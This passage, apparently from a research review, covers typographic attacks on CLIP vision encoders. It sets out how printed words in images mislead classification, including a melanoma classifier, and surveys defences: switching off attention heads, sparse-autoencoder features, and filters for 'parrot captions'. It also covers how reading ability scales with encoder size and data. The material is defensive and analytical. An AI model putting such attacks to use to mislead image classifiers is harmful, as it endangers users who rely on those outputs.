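| ViT-H | 53.1 | 15.2 | 54.1 | 21.3 | 29.7 | 8.1 |
| ViT-g | 50.0 | 12.0 | 46.7 | 22.1 | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.0 | 11.9 | 61.9 | 16.7 | 23.2 | 6.1 |

From ViT-B to ViT-g, the larger encoders do worse on the photographed attacks in RTA-100, and their accuracy drop from typographic attacks on ImageNet-100-Typo grows from 27 to 37 points. But ViT-bigG, the largest of the five, has the highest accuracy on both attacked sets and the smallest drop. Five encoders are too few to say whether ViT-g or ViT-bigG is the exception.

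The gains don't grow steadily with size either, but they show that a limited set of heads matters at every size. RTA-100 is the stronger test of this, because Hufe and colleagues used the training images of ImageNet-100-Typo to choose the heads. On the other two collections of photographed attacks, the circuits raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 stayed within 1 point of the original. The largest loss on any ordinary dataset was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on photographs of aircraft.

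Hufe and colleagues also tested a defence that finds text in the image and blurs it before the encoder processes the picture. Comparing this defence with switching off the circuit gives a rough estimate of how much of the word's influence goes through these heads. Blurring raised accuracy on ImageNet-100-Typo more in every encoder. Switching off the circuit achieved 92% of the gain from blurring in ViT-B, 88% in ViT-L and ViT-bigG, and 82% in ViT-H, but only 67% in ViT-g. A good deal of the word's effect in ViT-g must therefore pass through heads that the search left out. These percentages may be a little too high, since the text detector probably misses some words.

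Switching off the circuit also makes the encoders worse at reading. In a word-recognition test with a short list of candidate words, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and ViT-bigG's from 74.8% to 54.5%. ViT-bigG still read more than half of the words correctly, so text must also reach its class token by another route.

The same method worked on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L for classifying skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, printing misleading labels on the images lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off a circuit chosen for this model raised accuracy on those images to 81.4%, while accuracy on clean images was 84.4%.

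### Do other methods find the same heads?

A head can give a lot of weight to text without copying anything that identifies the word. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore scored heads by what they copy as well as by where their attention goes. They drew many random directions in the space of each head's output. For a direction *u*, the contribution of patch *j* is

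$$A_j\,\bigl(V_j(u) - F(u)\bigr)$$

where *A*ⱼ is the weight on the patch, *V*ⱼ(*u*) measures how far the patch's content points along *u*, and *F*(*u*) is the weighted average of that quantity over all positions. The result is positive if the patch receives attention and contains more of *u* than the average. Liu and colleagues compared the average positive contribution of patches with text to that of patches without it. They then selected the heads that stood out from the rest of their layer. This needs only 1,280 pictures and less than a minute of computing per encoder.

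The heads chosen by Liu and colleagues gave results similar to those of *Dyslexify*, and often better. Averaged over five encoders, accuracy with these heads was 71.7% on RTA-100 and 78.7% on the Materzyńska set, compared with 68.5% and 70.7% with the original *Dyslexify* circuits.

Liu and colleagues searched only the last 20% of layers, which in ViT-B/16 means the last two or three, so they can't have selected *Dyslexify*'s highest-scoring head, which is in layer 6. They don't report how many heads the two methods have in common. The methods still reach almost the same accuracy for this encoder on RTA-100, 68.7% and 68.3%. In ViT-H/14, switching off just four late heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 66.5%, while *Dyslexify* reached 68.3% with 24 heads. The word's influence seems to pass through several layers on its way to the final vector, and blocking it near the end can work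 about as well as blocking it earlier.

The undefended encoders in Liu and colleagues' study show the same pattern with size. The rate at which an encoder chose the written word on RTA-100 rose from 30.8% in ViT-B/16 to 45.8% in ViT-g/14, then fell to 32.5% in ViT-bigG/14. The arrangement of heads may also depend on size. Heads with high text scores were spread fairly evenly over the later layers of ViT-B/16, whereas ViT-H/14 had a gap from layer 22 to layer 26. That comparison covered only two encoders, so the difference may have nothing to do with size.

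*Label-Free Localization*, a follow-up by the same team, shows that the importance of individual heads is hard to predict. The team switched off late-layer heads one at a time and compared the effects with its rankings of the heads. The best rank correlation for the team's own scores was 0.71 in ViT-B/16 but only 0.40 in ViT-H/14. A selected group can still work well if it includes enough of the important heads, but a high text score is weak evidence that any single head in a large encoder matters.

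### From heads to features

A head's output mixes several kinds of information, and so does the class token. Researchers often separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j\,v_j$$

Each direction *v*ⱼ is a feature, *b* is a constant vector, and most activations *a*ⱼ are zero for any given picture. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as blond hair or printed text.

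Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, looked for text features in the last layer of a ViT-B/32. They selected features that were clearly more active on average when a picture had a word written on it, then added others that pointed in similar directions. These made up 495 of the 49,152 features, about 1%. Setting their activations to zero raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100 and from 54% to 79% on the Materzyńska set, while lowering accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points. Even in the last layer, the model represents text largely along directions that it doesn't need for naming objects. The word still changes the label because the image's similarity to a candidate phrase depends on all directions, including those that represent text.

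In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) examined that last step. They estimated how much each feature contributes to the match between a picture and a phrase by multiplying the feature's activation by the rate at which the similarity changes as the activation grows. They tested encoders from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 and found hundreds of features, including some in the larger encoders, that contributed to matches for unexpected reasons. Some responded to written text, while others reflected words with two meanings or quirks of the data.

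*Label-Free Localization* used a separate dictionary for each head, which helps separate detecting text from identifying a word. Replacing real words with scrambled letter shapes hardly changed the ranking of heads in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and changed it only moderately in ViT-H/14 (0.79), so the heads respond to anything that resembles writing. Many of the features inside them are more specific. When the image set contained 100 different words, 69% of the text features in the last layer of ViT-B/16 had the same word in at least five of the ten images that activated them most strongly. The same heads thus seem to detect writing and pass on which word it is.

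### Before and beyond the class token

Probes on the class token show when the word reaches that token, but not when the patches begin to represent it. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) found that the route begins before the word reaches the class token. They treated OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 as a graph whose connections carry the output of one head or MLP to the input of another. To test each connection, they took pairs of pictures with and without an attack word and replaced the signal from the attacked picture with the one from the clean picture. They kept the connections that mattered for the attack.

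Żukowska and colleagues then estimated how the word changes the signals at each point in this circuit, and subtracted that change from the signals for new pictures. With large printed text, the attack success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening in the early layers also reduced the success rate, but intervening on random circuits of the same size did not. They built the circuits for 13 known attack words, so these figures probably overstate how well the method would work against an unfamiliar word.

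Their findings are compatible with those of *Dyslexify* because the early layers can process letter shapes within the patches before the later heads copy the result to the class token. The word reaches the class token in "the second half of the layers", but the encoder starts to process it earlier.

*Dyslexify* leaves the patch vectors unchanged. This makes no difference to zero-shot classification with CLIP, which uses only the final class token. But many large vision-language models (LVLMs) pass the patch vectors to the language model, so information about the written word can still reach the language model, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge.

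Liu and colleagues tried to block this route in three families of large vision-language models, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, by setting the entire output of the selected heads to zero, including for the patches. Many of these models have no class token, so the researchers scored the heads using the top-left patch instead. Average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points for the Qwen models, 1.5 to 1.7 for Gemma, and 0.2 or less for InternVL.

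Those gains are far smaller than those for contrastive encoders, and not all of them depend on choosing the right heads. In *Label-Free Localization*, switching off random heads in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 helped about as much as switching off the selected ones, except on the hardest questions. There, switching off the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. In the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, switching off the selected heads changed the number of correct answers by at most three on any set of questions.

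## Why does training on web captions teach a model to read?

One image in LAION-2B, a public dataset of about two billion image-caption pairs, shows the slogan "Best Sheep Trainer Alive", and its caption is "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug". An encoder in training can match the caption to the image by recognising a mug, but other images in the batch may show mugs too. The slogan almost certainly identifies the right image. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) call a caption that repeats at least one word visible in its image a parrot caption, and argue in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* that such captions are the reason CLIP can read.

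### Counting parrot captions

Lin and colleagues first sorted the pictures in LAION-2B into 4,000 clusters of similar images, using CLIP's own vectors. They then ran a text-spotting program, DeepSolo, which finds writing in a picture and transcribes it, and compared the transcript with the caption. If *C* is the set of words in the caption and *T* the set of words in the transcript, the share of the caption that also appears in the picture is

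$$\frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|}$$

For the mug, this is 4 of 7 words, or 57%. For later experiments, they also removed the text from copies of the pictures by filling in the lettering from the surrounding pixels.

Of the 1.99 billion images, 1.08 billion (54.6%) contained text. On average, 15.4% of a caption's words also appeared in its image, or 28.2% among images with text. These figures count only exact matches, so they miss any word with a misread letter. When Lin and colleagues allowed small spelling differences, the overall average rose to 30.5%. The true share is probably between 15.4% and 30.5%, since the looser matching can also pair different words that look alike.

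The number of parrot captions is less clear. Lin and colleagues write in their introduction that over 90% of captions share at least one word with the text in the image, but their table lists 664 million such images, which is 61% of the images with text and 33% of all images. The table is the safer source, though the higher figure might come from fuzzy matching, for which they give no caption count.

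A much smaller count by hand gives a similar result. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by which parts of the image matched the caption. In 19.1% of pairs, both the text in the image and the rest of the image matched. In another 20.7%, many of them book covers, only the text matched. So for about a fifth of the dataset, a model has to read the text to learn which caption belongs to which image.

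Parrot captions are less common in CC12M, a dataset whose creators selected web images by fixed rules, without using CLIP. Lin and colleagues found that 37.1% of its images contain text and that 6.2% of caption words exactly match words in the image.

### Erasing the text

A caption can repeat a word written in a picture even if that word has little effect on how well the caption and picture match. To test how much the written text matters, Lin and colleagues erased it from pictures and compared the CLIP scores before and after. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between a CLIP model's embeddings of a picture and its caption, computed here with OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

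| LAION-2B images with text | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.336 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Random areas erased instead | 0.326 |
| Only words from the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Random areas erased instead | 0.334 |

Erasing text lowered the score about four times as much as erasing random areas did. The random areas had the shapes of text areas in other images, so they were about the same size on average. Nearly all of the effect of erasing text came from words that the caption repeats. But in some images, erasing the text raised the score because the text had nothing to do with the caption.

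The test probably overstates the effect of text on ordinary web pictures, because LAION's creators had already used the same encoder to discard pairs that scored below 0.28, so pairs with helpful text were more likely to remain. CC12M wasn't filtered this way. Erasing all text in CC12M lowered the mean score across the whole dataset from 0.302 to 0.291. The program found no text in 63% of the pictures, so their scores couldn't change, and the average fall among the others must have been about 0.029, compared with 0.038 in LAION-2B. Lin and colleagues conclude that CC12M is not significantly biased towards parrot captions, but this calculation suggests that text affects the match there too. They don't report a random-erasure comparison for CC12M.

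### Training on parrot captions

Lin and colleagues tested what these captions teach by training small CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B with the same settings. A ViT-B trained on 12 million random image-caption pairs reached 31.4% accuracy on ImageNet. It reached 37.0% when trained on 12 million pairs whose images contained no text, but only 12.9% when all the images contained text.

Accuracy seems to drop because captions repeat the text in images, not because the images contain text. In a smaller experiment with 3 million pairs, a ViT-B reached 13.2% accuracy when every image contained text but no caption repeated any of it, about the same as with random pairs (13.1%). Accuracy fell to 2.9% when at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in its image.

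Lin and colleagues also selected pairs by how much the CLIP score fell when they erased the text from the image. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had an average CLIP score of 0.376, compared with 0.319 for pairs whose score rose. But a model trained on the first group reached only 0.6% on ImageNet, while one trained on the second reached 12.3%. Pairs with high CLIP scores can therefore be nearly useless as training data, at least for recognising objects.

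Lin and colleagues measured reading in these models by rendering single words on blank backgrounds and comparing each picture's vector with the vector for the same word as typed text. Models trained only on images with text scored highest, and those trained on images without text scored lowest. Among images with text, raising the share of repeated words did not improve the score further. Lin and colleagues suggest the reason is that captions with more repetition tend to be shorter, but they did not test this explanation. Selecting pairs by the fall in CLIP score did improve the reading score.

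They repeated the experiment with BLIP, a model that can answer questions and write captions. After training it on 3 million pairs, they fine-tuned it for each task. TextVQA and TextCaps require reading, while VQAv2 and COCO mostly don't. The question-answering columns below give accuracy in percent, and the captioning columns give a score for similarity to human captions.

| Training pairs | TextVQA questions | TextCaps captions | VQAv2 questions | COCO captions |
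|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text in images | 13.7 | 41.5 | 71.2 | 116.2 |
| Random | 15.4 | 53.7 | 71.1 | 115.6 |
| Text in every image | 19.1 | 92.1 | 68.9 | 108.9 |
| CLIP score falls by ≥ 0.2 without text | 21.1 | 94.4 | 66.0 | 98.7 |
| CLIP score falls by ≥ 0.3 without text | 18.4 | 91.1 | 64.2 | 95.3 |

Training on text made the model much better at reading but moderately worse at everything else. With the most extreme subset, even reading got worse. A model probably needs some ordinary pictures to answer questions about the text in a scene.

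### How CLIP scores shape the next dataset

A CLIP model's ability to read can affect the training data for later models, because LAION used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to score image-caption pairs and dropped those below a threshold. A pair might score 0.26 without the writing in its image, just below the threshold. If the caption repeats that writing, and the match adds about 0.03 to the score, as in the erasure test, the pair passes.

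An extra 0.03 makes a large difference to selection. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of filtering training data, using CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion unfiltered pairs from the web. About 30% of CommonPool's pairs score above 0.281 with the same encoder, and 50% score above 0.247. Text in the image can therefore move a pair from near the middle of the ranking into the top 30%.

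Westerhoff and colleagues used the handwritten notes in SCAM to test models trained on differently filtered versions of this pool. All the models in the table are ViT-B/16 encoders. The dataset sizes and ImageNet accuracies come from Gadre and colleagues.

| Training data | Pairs | Samples seen | ImageNet (%) | SCAM (%) | Typographic drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-large, unfiltered | 1.28 billion | 1.28 billion | 45.9 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
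| Text-based filter | 317 million | 1.28 billion | 56.1 | 91.8 | 6.5 |
| Image-based filter | 293 million | 1.28 billion | 57.2 | 91.0 | 7.5 |
| LAION's filter | 130 million | 1.28 billion | 55.3 | 79.2 | 18.4 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 384 million | 1.28 billion | 57.8 | 71.2 | 27.4 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 34 billion | 70.2 | 69.2 | 29.6 |
| OpenAI's dataset | 400 million | 13 billion | 68.3 | 39.7 | 57.9 |

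The text-based filter keeps image-caption pairs whose English captions mention one of ImageNet's categories. Despite its name, it doesn't remove pictures that contain writing. The image-based filter keeps pictures that resemble those in ImageNet.

The best comparison is between the text-based filter and the CLIP-score filter. The two models processed the same number of samples and have similar accuracy on ImageNet, but their accuracy on SCAM differs by 21 points, so better training in general can't explain the gap. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that filtering by CLIP score appears to pass on the susceptibility of the scoring model, in this case OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which scores only 40.1% on SCAM. This is plausible, but they don't report how many parrot captions each filter let through.

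The LAION-2B model saw about 27 times as many samples, so it is not part of this controlled comparison. Its score of 69.2% could reflect the longer training as much as the filter, because encoders also tend to become more vulnerable as they see more samples.

The models in the first five rows might also be robust partly because they had so little training that they read poorly. This is less of a worry for a second set of models, larger ViT-L/14 encoders that each saw 13 billion samples. The model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 74.7% on SCAM, and the one trained with the CLIP-score filter scored 57.6%, with the same accuracy on clean photographs. But the model trained with LAION's filter scored 74.9%, no worse than the one trained without a filter. LAION's filter uses a different scoring model, ViT-B/32, which is less vulnerable than ViT-L/14. It also removes captions in other languages,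 so the scoring model may not fully explain the difference between the two filters.

### Reading came before the filter

CLIP-score filtering can't be the source of CLIP's ability to read, because OpenAI had no CLIP model when it assembled its first dataset. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), OpenAI kept image-text pairs whose text contained an entry from a list of common words, word pairs and names, up to 20,000 pairs per entry. The models trained on this dataset are nevertheless the CLIP encoders most vulnerable to typographic attacks for their size in the SCAM survey.

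MetaCLIP openly reproduces this recipe and also selects its data by keywords, as *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) explains. Its ViT-B/16 encoders score 58.7% and 60.8% on SCAM, below the 69.2% of the model trained on LAION-2B, so data selected without CLIP scores can produce a more vulnerable model than data selected with them. Keywords alone don't seem to be the problem, since the text-based filter in the table also uses them and gives the most robust model there. The reason for the unusual vulnerability of OpenAI's models is unknown, because their dataset is private and nobody has published parrot-caption counts for it.

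The feedback loop is thus a way to amplify a preference for text that ordinary web data can already teach.

### Filters that discount the writing

Maini and colleagues developed the T-MARS filter to remove pictures that match their captions only through text. It detects text in each picture and covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. It then computes the CLIP score of the covered picture and discards the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. Models train on the remaining pictures with their text uncovered.

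On the 500 pairs that Maini and colleagues had sorted by hand, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 pictures in which only the text matched the caption. It kept 46 of the 96 in which both the text and the rest of the picture matched. An older method, which removes every picture whose text overlaps with the caption by at least five consecutive characters, kept only 21 of those 96. T-MARS also wrongly discarded 76 of the 234 pictures that matched the caption without any text.

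A ViT-B/32 trained on a pool of 64 million LAION pairs reached 20.4% accuracy on ImageNet without further filtering. Keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores gave 20.1%, removing pictures with overlapping text gave 23.1%, and T-MARS gave 25.8%. On the 128-million-pair version of CommonPool, T-MARS reached 33.0%, compared with 27.3% for the CLIP-score filter.

A further experiment shows why it helps to keep pictures that contain both the right object and matching text. Maini and colleagues started with 180,000 ordinary image-caption pairs, added pairs of one type at a time, and measured the change in accuracy per million added pairs. Pictures with only matching text lowered accuracy by 0.89, slightly more than pairs with the wrong picture (0.80). Pictures of the right object raised it by 0.23 without text, 0.24 with unrelated text and 0.27 with matching text.

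*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) tried a simpler approach, computing the CLIP score on a mirror image of each picture, which makes any writing hard to read. Filtering by this score worked better than filtering by the ordinary score when 40% of the data or less was kept, especially at 10% and 20%.

These studies measured recognition, not vulnerability to typographic attacks. T-MARS keeps many pictures in which matching text appears beside the object, and these could still teach a model to read. T-MARS may therefore improve recognition more than it reduces vulnerability.

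Lin and colleagues removed every LAION-2B image in which their program had found text. They then kept only pairs with high CLIP scores and attractive images, removed duplicates, and trained a model on the remaining 107 million. The average similarity between an image of a word and the same word as text was 0.163 for this model, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 0.368 for a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. Its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 52.6% compared with 63.3% and 66.6%, although the smaller dataset could explain much of that gap.

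The similarity scores average only matching pairs, so a model that gives every picture and phrase a fairly high similarity would score well without reading anything. One result in the same table shows that the scores can be a poor guide to how a model handles attacks. The encoder trained on unfiltered CommonPool-large scores 0.338, higher than OpenAI's ViT-B/32, yet on SCAM it chooses the object 88.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for OpenAI's model.

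### Newer datasets and captions

Researchers still commonly select training data by CLIP score. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tested another measure of how informative a caption is and found that, on its own, it didn't beat the CLIP score. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code designed filters for CommonPool, and the baseline was again the top 30% of pairs as scored by a ViT-L/14. Researchers who use that baseline may be passing the same preference for text on to their models.

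The preference also affects evaluations. *TikZero* (2025) found that some models that draw scientific figures from captions got high CLIP scores partly by copying words from the caption into the figure. When a letter-substitution cipher made the text unreadable, models that received the caption as text kept 34–51% of their original score, while most of the others kept 61–78%.

Another option is to replace the web captions. *OpenVision* (2025) trained encoders on captions that a language model had written for the pictures in a filtered part of CommonPool. Going back to the original captions lowered performance on most tests that combine pictures and language. In *OpenVision 2* (2025), a chatbot using a ViT-L/14 trained on generated captions scored 59.0% on TextVQA, compared with 53.0% using a CLIP encoder trained on the web captions. On OCRBench, a test of text recognition, it scored 327 compared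 with 131. The two encoders also differ in their training method, since OpenVision 2 learns by generating captions, so the captions may not explain the whole gain. Still, generated captions don't seem to make an encoder worse at reading. Neither study tested whether they make an encoder harder to mislead.

### Learning to read without captions

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained encoders on two billion pictures from MetaCLIP's data without the captions, and trained CLIP models on the same pictures with the captions. One of the caption-free methods, the masked autoencoder, hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. To test the encoders, they froze each one, connected it to the same language model, and trained that model to answer questions about pictures.

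The caption-free encoders did well even on questions about charts and written text. After training on eight billion pictures, the largest one, with 7 billion parameters, matched a CLIP model of the same size on these questions. Training on a higher proportion of pictures that contained text was especially helpful. Encoders trained only on ImageNet did worse and didn't improve with size.

An encoder therefore doesn't need parrot captions to represent writing in enough detail for a language model to use, though it seems to need many pictures that contain writing. But these encoders never learned to connect the shape of the word "taxi" with its meaning. The language model learned that later, from questions and answers. CLIP learns the connection from captions during training, and without it a written word couldn't raise a picture's similarity to "a photo of a taxi".

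This limits what one can conclude from Lin and colleagues' claim that parrot captions, "instead of emergence", are the source of CLIP's reading. An emergent ability, in the usual sense, is one that small models lack and larger models have. Their experiments show that the data matters, since changing the image-caption pairs made reading much better or worse even with the model and the amount of training held fixed. But it may still be that only a large enough model learns to read well from the right pairs. To rule that out, they would have needed to train models of very different sizes on the same pairs, and they trained only a ViT-B and a ResNet-50, both small by current standards.

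## Do larger encoders read text better?

Larger encoders usually read text better, but extra parameters are probably not the main reason. The larger models in a family often also process images in finer detail or train on more of them, and both seem to improve reading more reliably than adding parameters does. This evidence comes from tests that measure only reading, on images without misleading words.

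### Tests of reading

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on Rendered SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews turned into images. The model has to read each sentence and understand enough of it to decide whether it is positive or negative. Guessing scores about 50%. With 1,821 test images, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 2 points, so small differences between encoders may be due to chance.

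Other tests use shorter text. SVHN contains digits from house numbers in street photographs, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. In word recognition, the encoder receives a picture of a single word, often cropped from a photograph, and picks the word from a list. Hufe and colleagues' largest encoder scored 19 points higher than their smallest on one such test.

Questions about signs, charts or documents require connecting the encoder to a language model, as Fan and colleagues did.

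The scores depend on the method as well as the encoder. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classifies 87.2% of MNIST digits correctly zero-shot, but a linear probe on the same encoder reaches 99.2%. The encoder's features therefore separate the digits almost perfectly, so most of the zero-shot errors must come from matching digits to phrases.

Easy tests, such as the 100-word probe that was nearly perfect at every size, can hide real differences in reading, so harder tests are needed to see them clearly. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned encoders from ViT-B/32 to ViT-g/14 on SVHN, and these also all scored high, between 95% and 98%. Among those trained on LAION-2B, accuracy rose by only 2 points from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, but this cut the error rate by more than 40%, from 4.5% to 2.6%.

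### Scores across CLIP's sizes

Larger CLIP encoders scored clearly higher in linear probes on Rendered SST-2. The smallest of the convolutional networks, RN50, scored 72.6%, and the much larger RN50x16 scored 80.0%. Among the vision transformers, ViT-B/16 scored 75.5% and ViT-L/14 scored 80.8%. Image classifiers trained without captions mostly scored between 52% and 59%, and the larger ones did little better than the smaller ones, so size doesn't help much when training doesn't reward reading text.

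This comparison doesn't isolate parameters, though. CLIP's larger convolutional networks also receive larger images, and ViT-L/14 has slightly smaller patches than ViT-B/16.

OpenAI's models still read house numbers poorly. When Cherti and colleagues tested them zero-shot on SVHN, ViT-B/32 scored 31.6%, ViT-B/16 52.0% and ViT-L/14 58.5%, so even the best of the three misidentified about two digits in five.

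Cherti and colleagues also trained their own encoders on LAION-2B. The table shows zero-shot accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Samples seen | Rendered SST-2 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 34 billion | 57.2 | 43.5 | 67.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34 billion | 59.8 | 51.4 | 66.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 34 billion | 59.3 | 46.3 | 54.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 34 billion | 64.1 | 56.1 | 72.9 |
| ViT-g/14 | 13 billion | 64.6 | 60.3 | 69.0 |

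The two largest encoders did best on all three tests, but ViT-L/14 did worse than the smaller ViT-B/16 on all three. ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 give the best comparison for the effect of parameters, because they have the same patch size and were trained on the same number of samples. The image encoder grows from 304 million to 632 million parameters, and accuracy rises by 5 points on Rendered SST-2, 10 on SVHN and 18 on MNIST. Some of this gain may come from the text encoder, which is also larger in ViT-H/14.

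The digit scores are too unstable to support a strong conclusion. Cherti and colleagues list SVHN results for some of the same encoders in a second table, where ViT-g/14 scores 39.3% instead of 60.3%, below ViT-B/32 at 41.7%. The scores probably differ between the tables because the candidate labels were phrased differently. Rendered SST-2 scores are reported only once, so their stability is unknown, but the rise of about 7 points from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 is well outside the margin of error.

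### Scaling up without captions

Fan and colleagues compared training with and without captions on much larger encoders, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and controlled the training more tightly. They trained each encoder on one pass through the same two billion web pictures, at 224 by 224 pixels. The main caption-free method was DINOv2, which trains a network to give consistent outputs for different views of the same picture. The other was the masked autoencoder.

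To test each encoder, Fan and colleagues resized the output of its last layer to 576 vectors and passed these through a small network to the language model, Llama-3 8B Instruct. The table gives each encoder's average score on the four of their benchmarks that involve text: OCRBench, TextVQA, ChartQA (questions about charts) and DocVQA (questions about documents).

| Parameters | DINOv2 | Masked autoencoder | CLIP | DINOv2, ImageNet only |
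|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 23.3 | 26.5 | 36.5 | 20.3 |
| 2 billion | 26.8 | 30.2 | 36.1 | 20.6 |
| 3 billion | 28.3 | 31.1 | 36.8 | 20.6 |
| 5 billion | 30.2 | 32.7 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
| 7 billion | 31.4 | not trained | 35.3 | not trained |

Encoders trained on web images without captions got steadily better at reading text as they grew. CLIP encoders, which are trained with captions, didn't improve with size, though they read better than the caption-free encoders at every size. So reading can improve with size without captions, and training with captions didn't guarantee that improvement in the range of sizes tested.

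The averages understate how much the caption-free encoders improved, because most of a TextVQA score seems to come from something other than the encoder's ability to read text. Encoders trained only on ImageNet score about 45% on TextVQA but 5% or less on OCRBench. On OCRBench, the DINOv2 encoders rose from 9.4% at 1 billion parameters to 23.6% at 7 billion, while CLIP fell from 34.6% to 32.1%.

Fan and colleagues suggest that larger encoders are better at picking up the text in web pictures. If so, a smaller encoder should also read well when more of its training pictures contain text. They tested this with two filters, repeating pictures to keep the total at two billion samples. The first filter kept the 50.3% of pictures that contained readable text, and the second kept the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents. The average score of the 2-billion-parameter encoder rose from 26.8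 without a filter to 33.2 with the first and 40.4 with the second. The CLIP encoder of the same size, trained on the unfiltered pictures, scored lower than 40.4.

The choice of training pictures affected the average score more than a sevenfold difference in size. The 1-billion-parameter encoder trained on charts and documents averaged 34.5, compared with 31.4 for the 7-billion-parameter encoder trained without a filter. Part of that advantage comes from training on the kinds of picture that ChartQA and DocVQA use. On OCRBench, the two encoders were about level, at 24.1% and 23.6%.

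### Why did CLIP stop improving?

The 224-pixel image resolution can explain only part of the plateau. A letter-size page shrunk to 224 pixels across has about 26 pixels per inch, so 10-point type is less than 4 pixels high. This must limit the DocVQA scores, which stayed at 25% to 26% for all five CLIP encoders. But SigLIP 2 averaged 42.1 on the same four benchmarks at the same resolution, with an image encoder of only about 400 million parameters.

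Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP 2 on 40 billion samples, 20 times as many as Fan and colleagues used to train their CLIP encoders. The large CLIP encoders may have needed longer training. Fan and colleagues also used the same training settings for every size, which may not have suited the larger encoders.

Fan and colleagues used only the last layer of each encoder, so their scores may understate how well the larger CLIP encoders read. *Perception Encoder* (2025), a study from Meta, found that the best representations in its contrastively trained encoders were in the intermediate layers. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, Meta's encoders reached 94.6% on DocVQA. The setups are too different for a direct comparison, but contrastive training clearly doesn't prevent an encoder from reading text well.

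The plateau is also consistent with the gains in OpenCLIP, where the image encoders had about 1 billion parameters or fewer. Adding parameters may help contrastive encoders up to roughly that size, then do little without longer training or more detailed images.

### More samples or more pictures?

Fan and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter DINOv2 encoder on 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion samples, and its average rose from 26.7 to 31.4, 35.6 and 39.4, or about 4 points per doubling. Going from 1 to 7 billion parameters, with the number of samples fixed, added about 3 points per doubling. Doubling either one roughly doubles the computation, so in this experiment training on more samples improved reading more than enlarging the encoder did for the same increase in computation.

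The dataset held only two billion pictures, so the extra samples in the longer runs were repeats. Performance on the other kinds of question levelled off after two to four billion samples, but reading was still improving at eight billion. Learning to read small writing presumably takes longer than learning to recognise the general content of a picture.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, separated the number of training samples from the number of distinct pictures more thoroughly. They trained SigLIP encoders on 100 billion samples each, drawn from 1, 10 or 100 billion distinct image-caption pairs. Training used each pair about 100 times with the smallest set and once with the largest. They then connected the ViT-L/16 versions to PaliGemma, a model that answers in text, and fine-tuned it on 14 tasks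 that involve reading or diagrams.

The average scores were 66.8, 65.2 and 67.0 in one setup, and 69.5, 66.9 and 70.0 in the other. The setups differed in whether the encoder stayed frozen while PaliGemma trained. Wang and colleagues treat the unexpected drop at 10 billion distinct pairs as a sign of noise and find no consistent gain from adding more. These results cover only one encoder size and 224-pixel images, but they agree with Fan and colleagues' result that repeated pictures can keep improving reading.

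The training method can also improve reading without adding parameters. SigLIP 2 keeps SigLIP's architecture but adds training tasks, including captioning with a temporary decoder. Tschannen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this improves text recognition. In Fan and colleagues' tests at 224 pixels, the average rose from 39.5 for SigLIP to 42.1 for SigLIP 2. Further training in *SigLIP-HD by Fine-to-Coarse Supervision* (2026) raised SigLIP 2's score from 56.0% to 59.6% on DocVQA and from 61.6% to 65.2% on ChartQA without increasing the image resolution.

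### How much of a word fits in a patch?

A word 60 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image spans 60 / 32 ≈ 1.9 patches in a ViT-B/32 and 60 / 14 ≈ 4.3 in a ViT-L/14. Words rarely line up with patch edges, so the word usually touches three columns of patches in the ViT-B/32 and five in the ViT-L/14. If it has five letters, each 12 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch is wide enough for nearly three letters and a 14-pixel patch for just over one.

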